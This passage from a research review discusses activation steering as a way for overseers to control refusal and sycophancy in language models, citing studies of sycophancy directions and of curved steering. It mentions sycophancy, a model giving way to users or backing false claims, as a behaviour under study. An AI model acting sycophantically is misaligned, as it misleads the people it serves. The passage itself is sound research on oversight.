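The number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour also depends on what one measures. Refusal looks one-dimensional when a classifier records only whether the model refused. The differences between refusal directions matter if the overseer also cares whether the model calls a request harmful, impossible or unclear. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, by contrast, each direction mostly changed only its own kind of sycophantic behaviour. The angles between directions would not have predicted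 this difference between sycophancy and refusal, so an overseer has to test what each direction does.

None of the studies that steer along curves tests steering on a safety behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy as cases for future work and note that such concepts will probably show up in outputs less directly than weekdays do. Steering along a curve might help if a safety concept has ordered degrees, such as how confident a model is in a false claim or how far it gives way to a user. Testing this would require examples labelled by degree, but most safety datasets record only whether the behaviour occurred.
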